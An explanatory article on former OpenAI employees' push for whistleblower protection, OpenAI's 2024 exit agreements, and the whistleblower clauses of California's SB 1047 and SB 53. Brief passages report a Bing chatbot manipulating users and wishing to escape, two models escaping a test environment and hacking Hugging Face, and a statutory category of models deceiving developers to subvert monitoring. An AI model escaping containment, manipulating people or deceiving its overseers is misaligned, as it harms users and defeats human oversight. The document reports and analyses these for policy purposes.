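# Former OpenAI employees and the whistleblower clauses of California's SB 1047 and SB 53

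## Why former OpenAI employees wanted legal protection

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Each bill has a whistleblower clause, which forbids employers from silencing or punishing workers who report specified dangers or violations. Former OpenAI employees were among the most visible supporters of such protection. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 in favour of SB 1047.

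### Saunders and Kokotajlo

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of technical staff. He was on the alignment team, later the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to help people understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024. When someone asked him online why he had left, he at first answered "no comment", but that September he gave his reasons to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most jobs people do. He also said that internal security was weak, and that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

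Answering questions at the same hearing, Saunders said OpenAI often set a release date, promised it to customers, and only then worked out how much safety testing would fit (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and he did not want to stay at an organisation that would not take this seriously.

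Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. According to his forum profile, he had been a philosophy PhD student before working at the research groups AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

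Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" and didn't think they were coordinated. OpenAI rejected the claim that it was reckless. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

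Many people thought Kokotajlo's numbers were far too high, and critics had long accused effective altruism, a movement some of the former employees had ties to, of promoting doomsday scenarios. But readers don't have to share the forecasts to see the problem both men faced when they left OpenAI.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity, as "units" in a holding company that they earned gradually. Staff tended to regard their vested equity, the part they had already earned, as theirs, like salary they had already been paid.

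OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 began with a letter confirming the employee's resignation. Units would stop vesting on the last day of work, and anyone who already held vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units" (OpenAI, 2024).

The release was a longer contract in which the employee gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI over the job, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, except those that the law does not let people waive. The employee promised to keep the terms secret from everyone but a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. The employee also needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose "proprietary information", which included staffing, policies and "philosophies". A non-disparagement agreement with no end date barred disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably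 calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". In return, the employee only kept the units that had already vested. If OpenAI later established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

On its face, the contract let employees give information to any state or federal agency, though in 2024 it was hard to say which regulator would have known what to do with a warning about an AI model. The contract did stop employees from criticising OpenAI to journalists or the public.

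Kelsey Piper of Vox, who obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, found two cases in which employees had seven days to sign instead of 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he would lose access to future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into money. He would still own his units but have no obvious way to sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

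Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose all his vested equity, which he valued at roughly $1.7 million. In a forum thread about compensating him, he said the equity made up at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he had wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still limited what he could disclose.

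One commenter in that thread, who had signed about three nondisclosure agreements with OpenAI, called them standard and reasonable but found non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic", especially secret ones. Another replied that people under broad nondisclosure agreements tend to play it safe and share almost nothing, regardless of what the contract strictly forbids. Both points come up again in the debate over legal protection, because a whistleblower law has to leave trade secrets some protection without letting the fear of a lawsuit silence everyone.

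The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Piper published her first report on them. Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing when he left, had shared details with her. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the central passage on his blog the same day, including the point that a former employee broke the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. That restriction is probably a major reason the provision had stayed out of the news since 2019.

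Altman apologised a day later. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month before. Piper then published documents that cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the holding company's April 2023 incorporation papers, under which former employees who did not sign a release lost their vested equity, and OpenAI alone decided who could sell in a tender offer.

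How much Altman knew is still disputed, and a signature does not prove that he read every clause. Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Markov made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so his testimony is hardly neutral, though it does come from a former insider.

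Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had withdrawn most of the terms people objected to. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the message to former staff, which said the company had not cancelled and would not cancel vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Taken literally, this promise covered Kokotajlo too. On tender offers, a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change. Former employees still had duties of confidentiality. OpenAI chose to make these changes under pressure from its staff and the press, and no law prevented it or a competitor from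 writing similar terms for employees who left later.

### Section 1102.5 and what it leaves out

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It covers employees of both private companies and public bodies, according to a whistleblowing notice from the university CSUDH. The text on FindLaw bars employers from adopting policies that prevent employees from disclosing certain information, and from retaliating against employees for disclosing it or because the employer believes they might. Employees may also refuse to take part in illegal activity. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee, and a court can order it to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

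The section protects employees only when they have "reasonable cause to believe" that what they report breaks a state or federal statute, or a rule or regulation at any level of government. The belief must have some basis in fact, so sincerity alone is not enough. The employee may turn out to be wrong, but what they suspect must be a breach of law.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The section covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry, but not reports to journalists or the general public. It also lets employers enforce their rules on trade secrets, and much of what a worrying report from an AI company would contain, such as test results or details of how a model works, might arguably count as one. The section's latest amendment took effect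 in January 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, so these rules applied when Saunders and Kokotajlo resigned.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out about the tests. Microsoft disputed this at the time and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until late 2023, nonetheless gave the Senate much the same account in September 2024, citing public reporting.

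The two companies had created the safety board themselves, and no statute required them to have one or to wait for its approval. If events happened as Kokotajlo described them, an OpenAI employee who reported them to the state would have been reporting the breach of a company procedure. On a plain reading, section 1102.5 would not have stopped OpenAI from firing the employee for making that report.

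A good lawyer might get around this, perhaps by arguing that the company had misled its investors. Toner told the senators that an employee in this position should not have to guess whether a problem is financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to offer protection. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that a failure to build safety features into a product may be unethical and harmful but still fall outside a strict reading of whistleblower law.

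### The Right to Warn letter

Former employees had made the same argument in public three months earlier. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, called on AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. TIME counted thirteen signatories, eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Saunders signed the letter, and Kokotajlo helped organise it. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge.

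The signatories argued that AI companies hold a lot of private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

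They put four requests to the companies:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- Support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
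- Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most demanding, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. A company might reasonably object that this leaves the employee to judge both how serious the risk is and whether the internal process has failed. The signatories in effect answered that any company could remove most of this difficulty by building a process that people trusted.

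By then, OpenAI had already agreed to much of the first request. The other three still depended on the voluntary cooperation of companies whose incentives the signatories distrusted, and Kokotajlo's group also called for legislation. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators.

In September, Saunders told the Senate that employees needed to know whom in government to contact, and that this person had to understand the problem and be able to act on it. He also wanted the law to protect employees who reported a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society" as well as those who reported a suspected crime. Toner added that the need for such protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If a legislature makes more of the dangerous practices illegal, section 1102.5 will cover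 reports of them without being amended. Otherwise, the legislature has to protect reports of danger even when no law is broken, and define which dangers count.

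## The August 2024 letter and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, ten days before the legislature's deadline to pass SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon signed the letter and copied it to Newsom and the State Assembly. He said OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI systems safely, but he objected that this was a job for the federal government.

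Kwon's main argument was about national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which he said federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He argued that the effort would suffer if states competed with those agencies for the few available specialists. He also preferred one set of national rules to a "patchwork of state laws", which he thought would weaken the United States against China. He warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from the state, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians. He accepted that states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Kwon did not mention the whistleblower clause.

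Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. Kwon named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and a planned state board, but he objected to a state running them rather than to what companies would have to do. Wiener overstated OpenAI's position when he said it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some of them.

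Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but he doubted that it would. He said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. He also argued that making companies test their models thoroughly would strengthen national security, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

### The former employees' argument

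Saunders and Kokotajlo replied to their former employer within two days. One copy of their letter, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), is dated 22 August, and another, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated 23 August. They addressed it to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature's two houses, Mike McGuire and Robert Rivas, and shared it first with Politico, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024).

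They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They warned that companies racing to build AGI might create systems capable of critical harm, for example by enabling cyberattacks or biological weapons. As in the Right to Warn letter, they said the public could not rely on what companies chose to disclose. They argued that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know", so silencing those employees endangers everyone.

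This part of their case assumes only that staff see test results and broken procedures before outsiders do, which is a much weaker claim than any forecast of when AGI will arrive. But employees can misread what they see or know only part of it, so the argument works best if they can report to someone able to check what they say.

SB 1047 offered something like that, and Saunders and Kokotajlo praised several of its provisions. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, and could face consequences if misleading the public led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Employees could go to the Attorney General if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The two men also approved of letting companies redact sensitive information and of protecting only "disclosures to government officials."

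That last point is a concession, because in the Right to Warn letter both men had asked companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information when other channels failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had objected that this would give safety staff "carte blanche", although he agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *OpenAI #8*. A clause that covers only disclosures to officials avoids most of Achiam's objection, but it does not protect employees who go to the press after officials do nothing.

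### The charges against OpenAI

Saunders and Kokotajlo listed several incidents, with links to their evidence, to show why voluntary disclosure was not enough. They began with the exit agreements. Citing the Vox investigation, they wrote that OpenAI had demanded that they give up the right to criticise it "under threat of losing millions of dollars in vested equity". The documents Vox published support the substance of this claim. The two men did not mention that OpenAI had dropped most of the terms three months earlier, though a reversal under pressure was arguably a reason to want a law.

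They charged that the release of GPT-4 in India was premature and broke OpenAI's own safety rules. They cited the New York Times report in which Kokotajlo himself had described the episode, so the citation did not independently confirm it. Microsoft, which denied the charge, had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". Microsoft had also written that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4. That could be true even if Kokotajlo was right, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its worldwide release without having approved an earlier test in India.

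Later reporting supported Kokotajlo's account. The journalist Keach Hagey found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book excerpt. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker reported that one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the test when an employee asked her about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them it was "kind of completely ignored", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

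The central fact proved correct, but Saunders and Kokotajlo's wording of the charge obscures who did what. Microsoft ran the test and, according to Madhyamam, OpenAI advised against it. OpenAI's own failure seems to have come afterwards, when its leaders neither pursued the matter nor told the directors.

The two men also blamed OpenAI for supplying the technology behind Bing's chatbot, which in early 2023 "threatened and attempted to manipulate users". They cited press reports from the time. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, he was not happily married and it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that both companies hurried to reassure the public. According to Business Standard, Microsoft said it was still testing the product and collecting feedback, and it limited the chatbot's responses. Nobody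 disputed that the conversations took place, and they are fair evidence that a major company released a chatbot it could not reliably control, but Microsoft made the product and shares the responsibility.

On security, Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted Altman's assurance to the Senate of "strict internal security controls" with a New York Times report that a hacker had breached OpenAI. They added that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and linked to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage, especially by China, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He then received an official warning from human resources. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason for "a firing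 and not a warning".

The official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was that he had leaked information by sending a planning document to outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns, and the public evidence consists largely of his account and the company's. But if his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for using the kind of internal channel companies tell employees to use.

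The last charge concerned the departure of senior safety researchers. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism Fortune (2025) also reported. He later joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he gave this reason publicly as he left. Saunders had also complained of rushed safety testing. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, admitted that the company had "squeezed" one set of tests into a week, but considered that enough time. Held, the spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", according to the Sun Journal.

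Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Nobody could test that claim in 2024, and readers who doubted that such systems were coming had little reason to accept it.

### The four rebuttals

Responding to OpenAI's case against the bill, the former employees called the federal efforts Kwon had cited "woefully inadequate" because they neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Kwon had named three bills that OpenAI supported. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third promoted AI education. As he described them, none would have stopped a dangerous release. Kwon also relied on President Biden's executive order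 on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley later introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

They also argued that California could not wait for Congress, which could still override the state's law if it ever acted. They went too far in writing that Congress had "explicitly said" it would not pass meaningful regulation, because the report they linked to was about Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House, who could not speak for all of Congress. But the claim has held up well as a forecast. Much of the federal effort in 2025 went into blocking state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike one proposed moratorium, as the National Whistleblower Center (2025) recalled while urging Congress not to override state protections for whistleblowers. In February 2026 Wiener was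 still criticising attempts to revive a ten-year moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

Their third rebuttal was that AI developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that developers would have to show the public they were keeping those commitments and could be held accountable if they did not. That difference was large. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) lists annual outside audits and civil penalties among the bill's terms. Kwon had cited the same White House commitments as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously, but a company can sincerely promise to test its models and still dislike giving a state prosecutor power over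 how it does so.

The value of a voluntary promise depends on whether anyone can enforce it. OpenAI's (2025) account of how it was meeting its commitments describes a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees major releases, both of which are part of the company. OpenAI had also publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. By contrast, a watchdog claimed in 2026 that OpenAI had violated a law, SB 53, with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

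Finally, Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of an exodus "contrived". They said OpenAI had made the same threat over the EU's AI Act and had not left Europe, and that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Wiener made the same point about the bill's reach and called the threat a "tired argument". The bill's reach answers the worry that companies would move their headquarters to escape the law, but not Lofgren's other worry, that they might withhold models from the state. Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can say what companies would have done under it. But OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which gives little sign that it was preparing to leave a regulated market.

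### Anthropic's example and OpenAI's response

Saunders and Kokotajlo saw a contradiction in Altman's conduct because he had "repeatedly called for AI regulation" and now opposed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan have quoted his statement to the Senate that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including testing before release. The accusation has some force because the federal bills OpenAI preferred would have required so little of the company, although someone can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill.

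Saunders and Kokotajlo held up Anthropic as a better example. Anthropic had objected to specific parts of the bill, including the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any disaster. Wiener's amendments removed that power. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it remained wary of broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had obtained, but they valued how it had engaged. They wrote that OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

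The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is largely fair for their public letters. It applies less to private talks, because Kwon had thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion with OpenAI. Anthropic also supported the bill after weakening it, so a company that engages constructively may still leave the public with less protection.

Responding to the former employees, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. That letter predated the former employees' accusations and did not address them.

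### OpenAI's position on SB 53

OpenAI kept pressing for federal rules after the veto. In its 2025 policy proposal to the White House, it sought freedom from state laws, according to Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) again warned of a "patchwork" of state rules.

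Lehane did not mention SB 53 or whistleblowers. But his proposal could have affected both, because he did not say whether a company that complied through the EU or the federal government would still owe its employees the protections in California's law.

A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Its request of 21 August 2026 followed an incident in which two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

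In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted a less generous reading from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura said the extra costs could build a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would struggle to pay them. He also thought the rules might be necessary.

In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This appears to conflict with Quiroz-Gutierrez's report that the company lobbied against it in 2025, unless Lehane meant support after it became law. He now wanted states "to fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, much as Wiener had argued in reply to Kwon two years earlier.

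Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions whistleblowers in describing the August request. Lehane did not mention them in September either, though he endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and gene synthesis. OpenAI's proposals would give outsiders more information through company monitoring, mandatory notices and independent assessors, but would add nothing for an employee who believed the company had missed or kept quiet about a danger.

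## What the whistleblower clauses protect

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 with its whistleblower clause in section 22607. SB 53's clause is now in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The table compares the final texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected workers | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Covered employees: those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
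| Subject of the report | A breach of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipient | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause (good faith for the internal channel) | Reasonable cause (good faith for the internal channel) |
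| Remedies | Injunctions; the Attorney General could also sue for damages and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Injunctions, attorney's fees and a favourable burden of proof; a $10,000 penalty through section 1102.5 |

Unlike section 1102.5, both clauses cover dangers that break no law. Under SB 1047, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

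SB 53 has no such catch-all. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with one of those weapons, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

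### Covered employees and everyone else

SB 53's clause applies to frontier developers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as large. More companies have probably become large frontier developers since.

It is not obvious who at these companies is a covered employee. The definition depends on critical safety incidents, of which the Labor Code lists four kinds:

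- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

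Because the list includes model-weight theft that damages property, the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the few safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. Saunders, an alignment researcher, would have had a decent claim to be covered. Kokotajlo's claim would have depended on whether forecasting AI progress counts as assessing risk.

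Section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects all other employees. It covers more than it did in 2024, because SB 53 turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken one of these duties is protected when reporting it to a government agency. If the company has broken no law, only covered employees are protected when they report a danger.

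### Recipients, contracts and the internal channel

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline, without going to the company first. The employee may also report to a "federal authority", but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, pointed out that the law does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts. SB 53 still covers reports to more recipients than SB 1047, whose own ban on retaliation covered only reports to two state officials.

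SB 53 also forbids any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, including one that section 1102.5 protects. It does not ban non-disparagement agreements as such. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement allowed reports to government agencies, so a company could probably still use similar terms to stop a departing employee from criticising it in the press. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 does not address equity clawbacks either. A company that took back equity to punish a protected report would presumably be retaliating unlawfully, but the clause does not protect someone who talks to a journalist.

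Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused. This should help directors learn of episodes like the India test without relying on chance as much.

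SB 1047's reporting channel would also have been open to contractors' staff and would have accepted reports about breaches of any law. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

### Remedies

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the protected report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If Aschenbrenner's security memo counted as a protected report, this burden on the company could decide a dispute like his, in which OpenAI blamed a leak and he blamed the memo.

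A court can also grant a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The injunction stays in force while the company appeals. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees.

Lawyers disagree about how clearly SB 53 gives employees a right to damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) tells employers that covered employees can sue for damages, while Luskin objects that the law does not specify compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay. The law refers to civil actions by employees and preserves every other remedy under state law, so the firm's reading seems better, though courts will have to settle the details.

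SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies when a large developer fails to publish required documents, report incidents, speak truthfully or follow its own framework, but not when it retaliates against a whistleblower. For retaliation, the Institute for Law & AI points to the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5. The AI Whistleblower Initiative calls this insufficient because staff at frontier companies often earn in the medium to high six figures. That seems right, given that Kokotajlo alone had about $1.7 million at stake. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent than the penalty. SB 53's whistleblower clause has no penalty of its own, so even the $10,000 may not apply if the employee reported a danger but no breach of law.

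### Criticisms of SB 53's clause

Contractors are the largest group the clause leaves out, and AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that outside evaluators have no protection, so a nondisclosure agreement can stop them from taking a concern to the company's board or a regulator. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that some contractors count as employees.

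Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrow coverage. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. This would be a strong argument for limiting disclosures to the press, but it is weaker for reports to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and directs officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on.

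The harm threshold is also high. Read literally, SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who foresees 49 deaths and reports the danger, unless the company has also broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York, where whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It also notes that SB 53 excludes cyberattacks that a human directs a model to commit, however large, and might exclude hundreds of deaths that occur in separate incidents. Luskin objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity because the government's nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful but harmed people. SB 1047's threshold was high too, but its catch-all for comparable harms would have protected more reports.

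An employee needs reasonable cause to believe a risk would cause a certain amount of damage, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated this burden in saying that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The Institute considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. But it is hard to know what counts as reasonable cause when nobody can estimate the risk well, and cautious employees may stay silent.

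SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the internal channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee who sincerely suspects a catastrophic danger may use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes them, the law protects them only if they also had reasonable cause. An employee with a vague but honest worry therefore depends on the company to keep the channel anonymous. The legislature could have fixed this by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel. That would have posed little risk to trade secrets because the information would stay inside the company.

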